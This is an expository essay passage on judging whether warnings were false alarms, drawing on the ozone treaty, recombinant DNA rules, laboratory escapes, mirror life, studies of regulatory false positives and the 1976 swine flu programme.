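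Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues asked a narrower question in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015). They also assumed 3% growth, but they stopped in 2013 and used actual winds and temperatures. Without the protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too. Because the study used real weather, the simulated ozone loss could not alter the winds, but this matters less over a short period than over a century.

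Paul Young and colleagues extended the calculation to plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021). Ultraviolet light can stunt plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. With 3% growth in the chemicals, they estimated that plants and soils would hold 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide could warm the world by 0.5–1.0°C, in addition to the warming from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the world's plants are to ultraviolet light.

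The most widely quoted health figures come from a 2020 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which estimated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cases of cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Only about one in 190 of the prevented cancers would have been fatal, because most would have been common kinds that doctors can usually cure. Many of these cases lie far in the future, since someone born in 2100 could develop skin cancer in the 2180s.

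The EPA's method compares a world with controls to one without them, using the past relationship between ultraviolet light and disease. It does not account for how people would change their habits as sunlight became more dangerous. With twice as much sunburning light, many people would surely cover up or stay indoors at midday. That would prevent some of the cancers, although having to avoid the sun would also be a harm caused by losing the ozone layer.

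### The weakest assumption

The assumed growth in emissions matters more than anything else in the long-range figures, because it compounds. If emissions in 1987 count as 1, different growth rates give these results:

| Growth per year | Emissions in 2013 | Emissions in 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 10.0 |

The highest estimate for 2013 is only about twice the lowest, but for 2065 it is ten times the lowest. This makes Chipperfield's results much more reliable than estimates for the second half of the century. Laboratory work and measurements can show how chlorine affects ozone, but not how many air conditioners people would have filled with CFCs in 2050.

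The history of CFC use supports more than one growth rate. Before 1974, use was growing much faster than 3% a year, and in the 1980s billions of people in China, India and other countries did not yet have refrigerators. But production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell after the 1974 warning and had only roughly returned to its old level by the time governments met in Montreal. Part of that pause came from Americans giving up spray cans, which was an effect of the warning rather than the treaty.

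Governments also seem unlikely to have done nothing for 80 years while the ozone layer disappeared. Even without a treaty, the Antarctic hole would have frightened many of them into acting. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were similar to what they would have chosen voluntarily. Later cuts are harder to explain that way, particularly in poorer countries, where the treaty's fund paid for much of the change. A model in which nobody ever limits CFCs shows how dangerous the chemicals were, but it overstates what the Montreal Protocol itself prevented if people would have acted later without it.

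Even if CFC emissions had not grown, the amount of CFCs in the air would have kept rising for decades, because people were releasing them much faster than sunlight was destroying them. The ozone layer would have continued to thin. A critic who rejects the estimates of a 67% loss and 443 million cancers therefore still has to accept that the cuts prevented substantial damage.

### Did the problem just disappear?

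In July 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh complained on Twitter that people had been told for years to panic about the ozone hole, and then everyone suddenly stopped mentioning it. He was suggesting that it had never been a serious problem. Many people replied that the discussion had stopped because the world had fixed the problem.

People lose interest in both false alarms and solved problems, so a drop in public attention doesn't show which one the ozone hole was. The measurements don't fit Walsh's claim of a false alarm. Ozone over Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third before the treaty existed, and data collected by aircraft showed that chlorine was responsible. Scientists also haven't stopped talking about the ozone layer. WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a full assessment every four years, and American agencies report on the hole every year.

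A similar argument was popular 30 years earlier, and it had a better example. In January 1992, scientists warned that a huge ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere, but it never did (Meadows, 1992). The columnist George Will was citing a "lengthening list" of environmental disasters that had not happened. But chlorine in the northern stratosphere was at record levels, and scientists thought that an unusually warm winter had prevented the clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone from forming. If so, the world avoided the hole by luck. In the cold Arctic winter of 2011, ozone loss was severe even though chlorine had declined by then.

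Walsh's critics were too optimistic in saying the problem was fixed. In 1999 Meadows reported that scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2050. WMO's summary of the 2022 assessment gives projected dates of around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment may change those dates. Its executive summary has already been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

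An exemption in the treaty is one reason the ozone layer's recovery is delayed. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these uses are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with debris from space, could postpone full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

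## What do biosafety rules show when no epidemic follows?

Biologists who began joining DNA from different species in the 1970s adopted safety rules before the work had harmed anyone, whereas governments agreed to protect the ozone layer when it was already thinning. No epidemic followed the DNA work, but that alone could not show whether the rules had been necessary. Experiments done under the rules later showed that most of the work was much safer than people had feared. The need for rules is easier to see with germs like smallpox, because people fall ill when those rules fail.

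### Rules for an unknown hazard

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources. Scientists usually copy, or "clone", it by putting it into bacteria. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* explains why other biologists, led by Robert Pollack, objected. SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might spread cancer genes between people.

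Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They said that nobody knew the risk, and they did not predict an epidemic.

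The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended letting most experiments go ahead under containment that matched their estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendation into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment.

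| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory bench and standard hygiene |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and warning signs |
| P3 | Air that flows into the room and not out of it, and safety cabinets for work that could create airborne droplets |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed glove boxes, showers on leaving, and treatment of air and waste |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, allowed *E. coli* K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain. EK2 required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the cloned DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because primate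 DNA seemed most likely to contain viruses that could infect people.

Laboratories with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, many companies did so voluntarily, and other countries adopted similar rules. So there was no large group of careless laboratories to compare with the careful ones. Suppose a biologist in 1976 thought there was a 10% chance that cloning was seriously dangerous, and that if it was, uncontained work would have a 50% chance of causing an outbreak within five years. If containment cut that 50% chance by 99%, five years without an outbreak should have lowered the biologist's estimate from 10% to about 9.95%. Without containment, five years with no outbreak should have lowered it to about 5%.

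### Testing the danger under containment

An escaped bacterium can spread only if it survives. K-12 came from a patient in 1922 and had lived in laboratories ever since. In two British studies published in 1975, volunteers swallowed billions of the cells, which usually disappeared within days and seldom passed plasmids (small loops of DNA) to the bacteria already living in the gut. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then made a much weaker strain, chi1776, which met the EK2 standard. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the gut, and bile killed it.

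Survival tests did not rule out that a foreign gene might make K-12 hardier or more harmful. Specialists in gut infections considered this at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They heard that researchers had deliberately put genes that help other strains of *E. coli* cause disease into K-12, and had still failed to turn it into an effective pathogen. The participants concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident.

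Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested the original fear about tumour viruses more directly. They chose polyoma virus, which infects mice very easily, can cause tumours in rodents and is not known to harm people. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, then gave mice large doses of the bacteria or of the DNA. Antibodies in a mouse's blood would reveal even a mild infection. They published the results in *Science* in 1979.

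| What the mice received | Result |
|---|---|
| Live bacteria carrying polyoma DNA, swallowed or injected | No infection |
| Purified plasmids with one copy of the viral DNA, injected | No infection |
| The viral DNA after an enzyme had cut it out of the plasmid, injected | Infection |
| Bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, injected | Some infections |

The third result shows that cloning had not damaged the viral DNA. Without that result, the researchers could not have ruled out that the mice stayed healthy because the DNA in the bacteria was broken. A similar test with a plant virus shows why this check is needed. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977), in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, found that a plasmid containing the virus's DNA did not infect plants. Three years later, another team cut cloned DNA of the same virus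 out of its plasmid and infected turnips with it.

The fourth result shows that the risk was not zero, because when two copies of the viral DNA sit end to end, a complete copy can break free and start an infection. But even then the cloned DNA was far less infectious than polyoma virus itself, which laboratories had handled for years, so putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it less dangerous. In a later experiment with newborn hamsters, live bacteria carrying the DNA caused no tumours, although injections of purified DNA sometimes did.

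Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that these experiments had not assessed all the risks. They were right that the tests were narrow. The experiments used one virus, and bacteria chosen for their weakness. They did not test whether bacteria could harm someone by producing a hormone or toxin in the gut, or whether other microbes would be safer or more dangerous hosts than *E. coli*. Testing a small number of animals also can't rule out a rare event. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3%. However, each mouse in the experiments received far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would probably swallow.

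### What happened when NIH relaxed the rules

NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, shortly before the polyoma papers appeared, relying partly on the evidence about K-12. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working animal protein. In January 1980 NIH moved most K-12 experiments to P1, and within a few years it had exempted most of them from the guidelines.

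NIH removed this precaution while exposure to the bacteria was growing enormously. Thousands of laboratories took up cloning, and by 1982 companies were growing *E. coli* in large tanks to make human insulin. There was still no outbreak. These years are much better evidence of safety than the years before 1979, because the bacteria were now contained by little more than ordinary hygiene. They don't show that every experiment was safe, since NIH relaxed the rules first for the work that looked safest and kept strict limits on cloning genes for powerful toxins.

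Experiments, as well as the lack of an epidemic, therefore showed that people who dismissed the danger of routine cloning in K-12 were right. This does not make the pause unreasonable, since nobody had done the experiments in 1974 and waiting a few months did little harm. Keeping expensive containment for routine work after 1977 was harder to justify. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the whole alarm a mistake. But the letter had called for an evaluation, and that evaluation showed that most of the rules could be dropped.

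### When known pathogens escape

People knew smallpox was dangerous without needing an experiment to show it. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, and she died the following month. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived.

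The laboratory was almost certainly the source, because no smallpox was left in nature and the virus matched a strain that the laboratory's staff had been handling. An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room Parker used. When the authorities prosecuted the university, its experts disputed this route, and the court acquitted the university. So the case shows that containment failed, but which part failed remains uncertain.

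The small number of cases in Birmingham also doesn't show how large an epidemic there would have been without the public health response. After the laboratory's containment failed, health officials traced and isolated Parker's contacts and vaccinated hundreds of people, and only her mother caught the disease. That response apparently worked, so the low case count isn't evidence that laboratory rules were unimportant.

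SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, provides three similar cases. Health authorities had stopped the main outbreak by July 2003, so later infections with the same virus pointed to laboratories. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, list these incidents, all of which they attribute to procedural errors:

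| Place | Date | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | 747 | 11 |

In Beijing the virus spread beyond the laboratory, and the mother of an infected researcher died. In each of the other two incidents, only one person was infected. That could be because officials isolated the patients quickly, because they were not very infectious, or both. The three incidents are good evidence that laboratories can restart an outbreak, but we can't tell from them how often an escape of SARS would turn into an epidemic.

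The largest escape since 2000 came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. In mid-2019 the factory used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that can cause long-lasting fever and joint pain in people. Bacteria survived in the waste gas and drifted over the neighbourhood. Blacksell and colleagues report 10,528 infections, but these were counted from antibody tests, and not everyone infected necessarily became ill. Brucellosis seldom spreads between people, and the same mistake could have been far worse with a germ that spreads more easily.

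### How common are laboratory accidents?

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 laboratory-acquired infections between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. One kind of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 states.

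These figures are incomplete. The total of 309 covers people who worked or studied in laboratories, so it leaves out almost everyone infected in Lanzhou, where one escape infected 34 times that number. The eight deaths don't include that of the researcher's mother in Beijing. Of the 16 escapes, four stayed within the laboratory's outer barrier, and most of the others caused no known infections.

Reporting is also very uneven. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, and all five cases from Africa were in South Africa. American laboratories surely did not have three-quarters of the world's accidents. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. When a disease is common, investigators may not be able to tell whether a worker caught it in the laboratory or in the community. Smallpox in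 1978 and SARS in late 2003 were easy to trace because they were not circulating anywhere else.

Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice the earlier count, over a period only three years longer. Some of the difference probably comes from finding more reports, so it doesn't show that accidents doubled. Neither count can give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with each germ or for how long.

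The same gap makes it hard to judge the strictest rules. About 81% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found involved germs in risk group 2, which covers moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. Only 1% involved risk group 4, which includes Ebola. The researchers suggest that stricter requirements may explain the difference, but note that far fewer people work with the most dangerous germs. A laboratory director could use the 1% figure to argue either that the rules work or that they are excessive.

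Evidence for a particular rule is stronger when investigators know how people became infected. An early survey found 50 cases of typhoid caught in laboratories. The route was known in 23, and in 16 of those the worker had been drawing liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Banning that practice would have prevented infections, whatever happened to the total number of cases. The total has probably fallen too. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, though writing to laboratories uncovers more cases than relying on published reports.

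### The warning about mirror life

Biologists now face another hazard that nobody has observed, as they did with recombinant DNA in 1974. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life almost always uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No one has made one, but chemists can make some large mirror molecules, and other researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts.

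In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against combining these two lines of work (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that a mirror bacterium could grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems would struggle to detect it, because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could therefore spread through soil, water and living hosts, and infect people, animals and plants. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only a small part of the world.

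They thought that making such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless "compelling evidence" emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also opposed making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but they did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Several members of the group had once wanted to create mirror life. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass, who attended, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Kate Adamala, who shared a grant that followed, later worked with others to find a flaw in the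 argument that mirror life is dangerous, and they could not. Their change of mind is some evidence that the concern is serious, since it went against their research interests, but they could still be wrong about how a mirror bacterium would behave.

Many institutions accepted the warning, and so far people are heeding it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders ruled out paying for work aimed at creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

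### What the sceptics dispute

Some sceptics mainly doubt that anyone could make mirror life. One expert quoted in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making it. That is a reason to think the danger is distant, but it doesn't show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. The 2024 warning also said that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away.

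Other critics question the biology. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one scientist, Dr. Perrin, thought the warning had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might help. Ornes also mentions critics who point out that some sugar chains already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. But Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a germ's proteins for immune cells, and did not reliably lead to antibodies. WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work. However, a whole bacterium might trigger immune responses that a single protein does not.

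The clearest dispute is about ecology. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a paper by Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, used mathematical models to conclude that mirror life was highly unlikely to become widespread. Natural organisms fill the world with nutrients of their own handedness, which a mirror organism would struggle to use.

One of their simpler models shows what the answer depends on. Natural and mirror bacteria compete for one scarce nutrient. The natural bacteria take it up at rate *α*ₙ and die at rate *δ*ₙ, while the mirror bacteria have rates *α*ₘ and *δ*ₘ. The natural bacteria multiply until the nutrient falls to *δ*ₙ/*α*ₙ, the level at which their births just balance their deaths. A few mirror bacteria can then increase only if

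*α*ₘ/*δ*ₘ > *α*ₙ/*δ*ₙ

Suppose mirror bacteria take up the nutrient half as well as natural bacteria. They can spread only if they die less than half as fast. If viruses and predators that can't attack mirror cells cause 80% of natural bacteria's deaths, the mirror bacteria will die at 20% of the natural rate and spread. If those viruses and predators cause only 30%, the mirror bacteria will die at 70% of the natural rate and disappear.

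In July 2026, six scientists, including several from the original group, replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the reassuring results came from models in which mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate. When mirror bacteria could escape their enemies in the models, invasion became possible, and often likely. They also pointed out that someone could engineer mirror bacteria to eat ordinary sugars, and that infected animals could keep reintroducing them to places where they would otherwise die out.

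The reply is right about the models. Pla-Mauri and colleagues say in their supplement that a mirror organism can win if its lower death rate outweighs its difficulty in feeding, so the paper doesn't justify its confident conclusion. But the models don't show that mirror bacteria would invade real soil or seawater either. Whether they would depends on what share of bacterial deaths there comes from enemies that mirror cells could escape, and on how badly mirror cells would feed.

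### What could settle the question if nobody makes mirror life?

If everyone heeds the warning, nobody will make a mirror organism, so even 50 years without a disaster will not be evidence for or against the warning.

Biologists also can't run an experiment like the polyoma one on mirror bacteria. Rowe and Martin could safely make the bacteria they were worried about because the likely worst outcome was infecting a mouse with a mouse virus. Making a mirror bacterium, even under containment, would create the organism that scientists have warned nobody should have. Adamala and colleagues argue that even a weakened version would be dangerous, because other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguards.

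Researchers can instead test separate steps of the argument without a living mirror cell. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, measure how many natural bacteria die from viruses and predators in different environments, and measure how well natural bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and some of their critics want the same experiments.

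The fear of untreatable infections would look much less justified if the results showed that immune cells detect and kill particles coated with mirror molecules about as well as they kill ordinary bacteria. It would look much more justified if immune cells ignored the particles and if freedom from viruses and predators would save most bacteria in most places. The sceptics need to refute only one step, because the argument for a global catastrophe depends on all of them. But they would have to refute it for every kind of mirror bacterium that someone might build, including ones engineered to feed better. The people who gave the warning could show that each step was likely, but without a mirror bacterium they could not show that the steps would combine as they fear.

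People therefore have to decide what to forbid before they know who is right, and some restrictions sacrifice more than others. Researchers lose little by giving up living mirror bacteria, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. The mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, is a harder case. Adamala would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks the gap is still large and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can.

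## How can a dismissal be shown to have been right?

Showing that a dismissal was right requires evidence about the hazard itself. Experiments on gene cloning in E. coli K-12 provided such evidence, as did the tests before 2000 that lowered the forecast of failures in embedded chips. It is much harder to say how often warnings turn out to be false. The best-known attempt to count false alarms accepted only four of 88 alleged cases, but its rules made it hard for a case to qualify.

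### The search for false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities had failed to act on early warnings. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The agency published an updated version in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

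They called a case a "regulatory false positive" if regulators had suspected that an activity was risky and taken measures to reduce the risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale) that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but a decision to do more research did not.

To find possible false alarms, the researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from four publications. For each case, the researchers looked for a verdict first from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and then from scientific journals. If the experts disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim of a false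 alarm.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics looked at one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
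| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case met both conditions | Saccharin |

Some of the critics' examples were very poor. The 28 real risks include the thinning of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

Saccharin is the clearest of the four false positives. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now accept that it does not cause bladder cancer in people, because the process that causes it in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans. Nobody could have known this in 1977, but the finding is evidence about the hazard itself and does not depend on counting how many saccharin users stayed healthy.

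The evidence on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects, took longer to settle. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review in 1981 concluded that food treated with moderate doses was safe to eat. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five good enough to support that conclusion on their own. Hansen and Tickner accepted the case as a false positive for consumers, but not for workers at irradiation plants.

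The third case, Southern corn leaf blight, looks more like luck than a false alarm. The disease devastated the American corn crop in 1970, so the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted in 1971 in case it returned. It did return, as the department had forecast, but did far less damage, probably because the weather was different. Anyone who dismissed the forecast was wrong about the disease and probably escaped the consequences because of the weather. The fourth case, the swine flu of 1976, is more complicated.

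### Did the rules favour the warners?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the study had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. To be safe, regulators often make high assumptions about a danger, and Cox objected that the study treated these as true values. For example, it took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. It also treated statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proof of cause. Rules like these can classify even a non-existent risk as real, which could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

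Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they tried to make their method clear enough for others to repeat. They remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. They also suggest that some industries deliberately spread claims of over-regulation to protect their products. That may explain why the critics' lists contained bad examples, but it doesn't answer Cox's complaint about how the study judged each example.

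The acid rain case shows another weakness, which is that a warning could have been classed as a "real risk" even if it overstated the damage tenfold. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. In 1996 a US government research programme reported that it had harmed some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but that most forests were not known to be affected. This refutes anyone who denied all harm, but it doesn't show that the original warnings were right about the amount of harm. Some of the 28 real risks could therefore also be false alarms in the sense used here, which includes hazards far smaller than the warner claimed.

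The high-confidence rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who dismissed the warning, and it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Most reviews of mobile phones had found no hazard from less than ten years of use, but too few people had used them for longer, so Hansen and Tickner reasonably left the case open. But a third of the 88 cases were left open, and readers who see only "four of 88" may assume that the warnings in all the others were sound. Among just the 28 real risks and the four false positives, one warning in eight was a false alarm.

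Leaving out unregulated alarms also hides some harmful mistakes. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, and ten of the paper's authors later withdrew its interpretation. By then the alarm had led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. This false alarm does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, 15 of the 43 cases would be false alarms, or 35%. That figure is probably too high, since nobody showed that all 11 were false, but the share depends heavily on how a false positive is defined.

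### Why "four of 88" is not a false-alarm rate

Suppose regulators acted on 1,000 warnings, and critics complained about 88 of them. We could study those 88 to learn how often the complaints were justified, but not how many of the other 912 warnings were false. The 912 would include false alarms that nobody wrote about as well as sound warnings. The 88 cases came from people looking for overreaction, so they are not a fair sample of warnings.

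The same problem undermines Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases in which authorities ignored a real danger. To compare the two rates, someone would have to list warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then follow all of them.

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, came closer to doing this. According to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected for a 1977 book, and judged them again with decades of later evidence. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 false, a false-alarm rate of 42%. This is not a general rate either, because warnings that cause public controversy may differ from other warnings. Mazur and Hansen's team also disagreed about some cases. Mazur counted a 1959 scare over weedkiller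 on cranberries as a false alarm, whereas Hansen's team considered it unresolved.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of news coverage made no difference. These findings can lend some support to dismissing a warning because of its source, but not because of how much publicity it received.

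The philosopher Daniel Steel used the historical record to argue that governments should lean towards precaution. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, explains that Steel found many long and damaging delays in dealing with environmental problems, but few rushes into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. This finding is narrower than a claim that false alarms are rare, because false alarms could be common but do little harm. It still depends on which cases historians have noticed. Boyer adds that it covers only health and the environment, while Steel applies the precautionary principle more widely, even to pre-emptive war.

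### The swine flu of 1976

In January 1976 an outbreak of respiratory disease began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. A/Victoria, the ordinary flu strain of that winter, caused much of it. But by 13 February laboratories had identified a swine flu virus in five soldiers, one of whom had died. This virus was similar to the one of 1918–1919, which killed 40–50 million people.

Scientists had several reasons to fear a pandemic. The virus was spreading between people, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. New flu strains had typically caused a small number of cases at the end of one season and an epidemic in the next. Some scientists also thought that major epidemics came every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who later wrote about the episode in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, warned that a pandemic might be imminent in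 a *New York Times* article published the day the laboratories identified the virus. But as *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* points out, a month after the outbreak there was still no evidence that a pandemic would or would not occur.

On 24 March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, quote the memo that made the case for it: the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed the plan. One member of the CDC's vaccine committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait for clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors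 had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

Vaccination began that autumn and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and the disease appeared to be at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, and swine flu did not return that winter.

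The vaccine cannot have ended the outbreak. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (2006), Gaydos, Top and colleagues found that the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, about eight months before vaccination began. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected between 142 and 230 of the base's roughly 6,000 recruits. It then disappeared, although new recruits kept arriving. Researchers tested 39 who arrived in late February, retested them five weeks later, and found no sign that any had caught it.

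Health officials also looked for the swine virus outside the base but never found it, though by 19 March they had confirmed A/Victoria in 301 people, including residents of 19 of New Jersey's 21 counties.

The vaccine did not avert a pandemic by preventing a second wave in the winter. About four-fifths of Americans had not received it, and the virus did not reappear in other countries either, which provide a rough comparison group.

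It is harder to tell whether the warning was a false alarm or people were lucky. The army routinely kept new recruits within their own companies for two weeks and on the base for four, which may have helped to contain the virus. A new virus can also die out by chance before it reaches enough people. But this one stopped spreading even in crowded barracks full of young people without immunity, so it was probably not very contagious.

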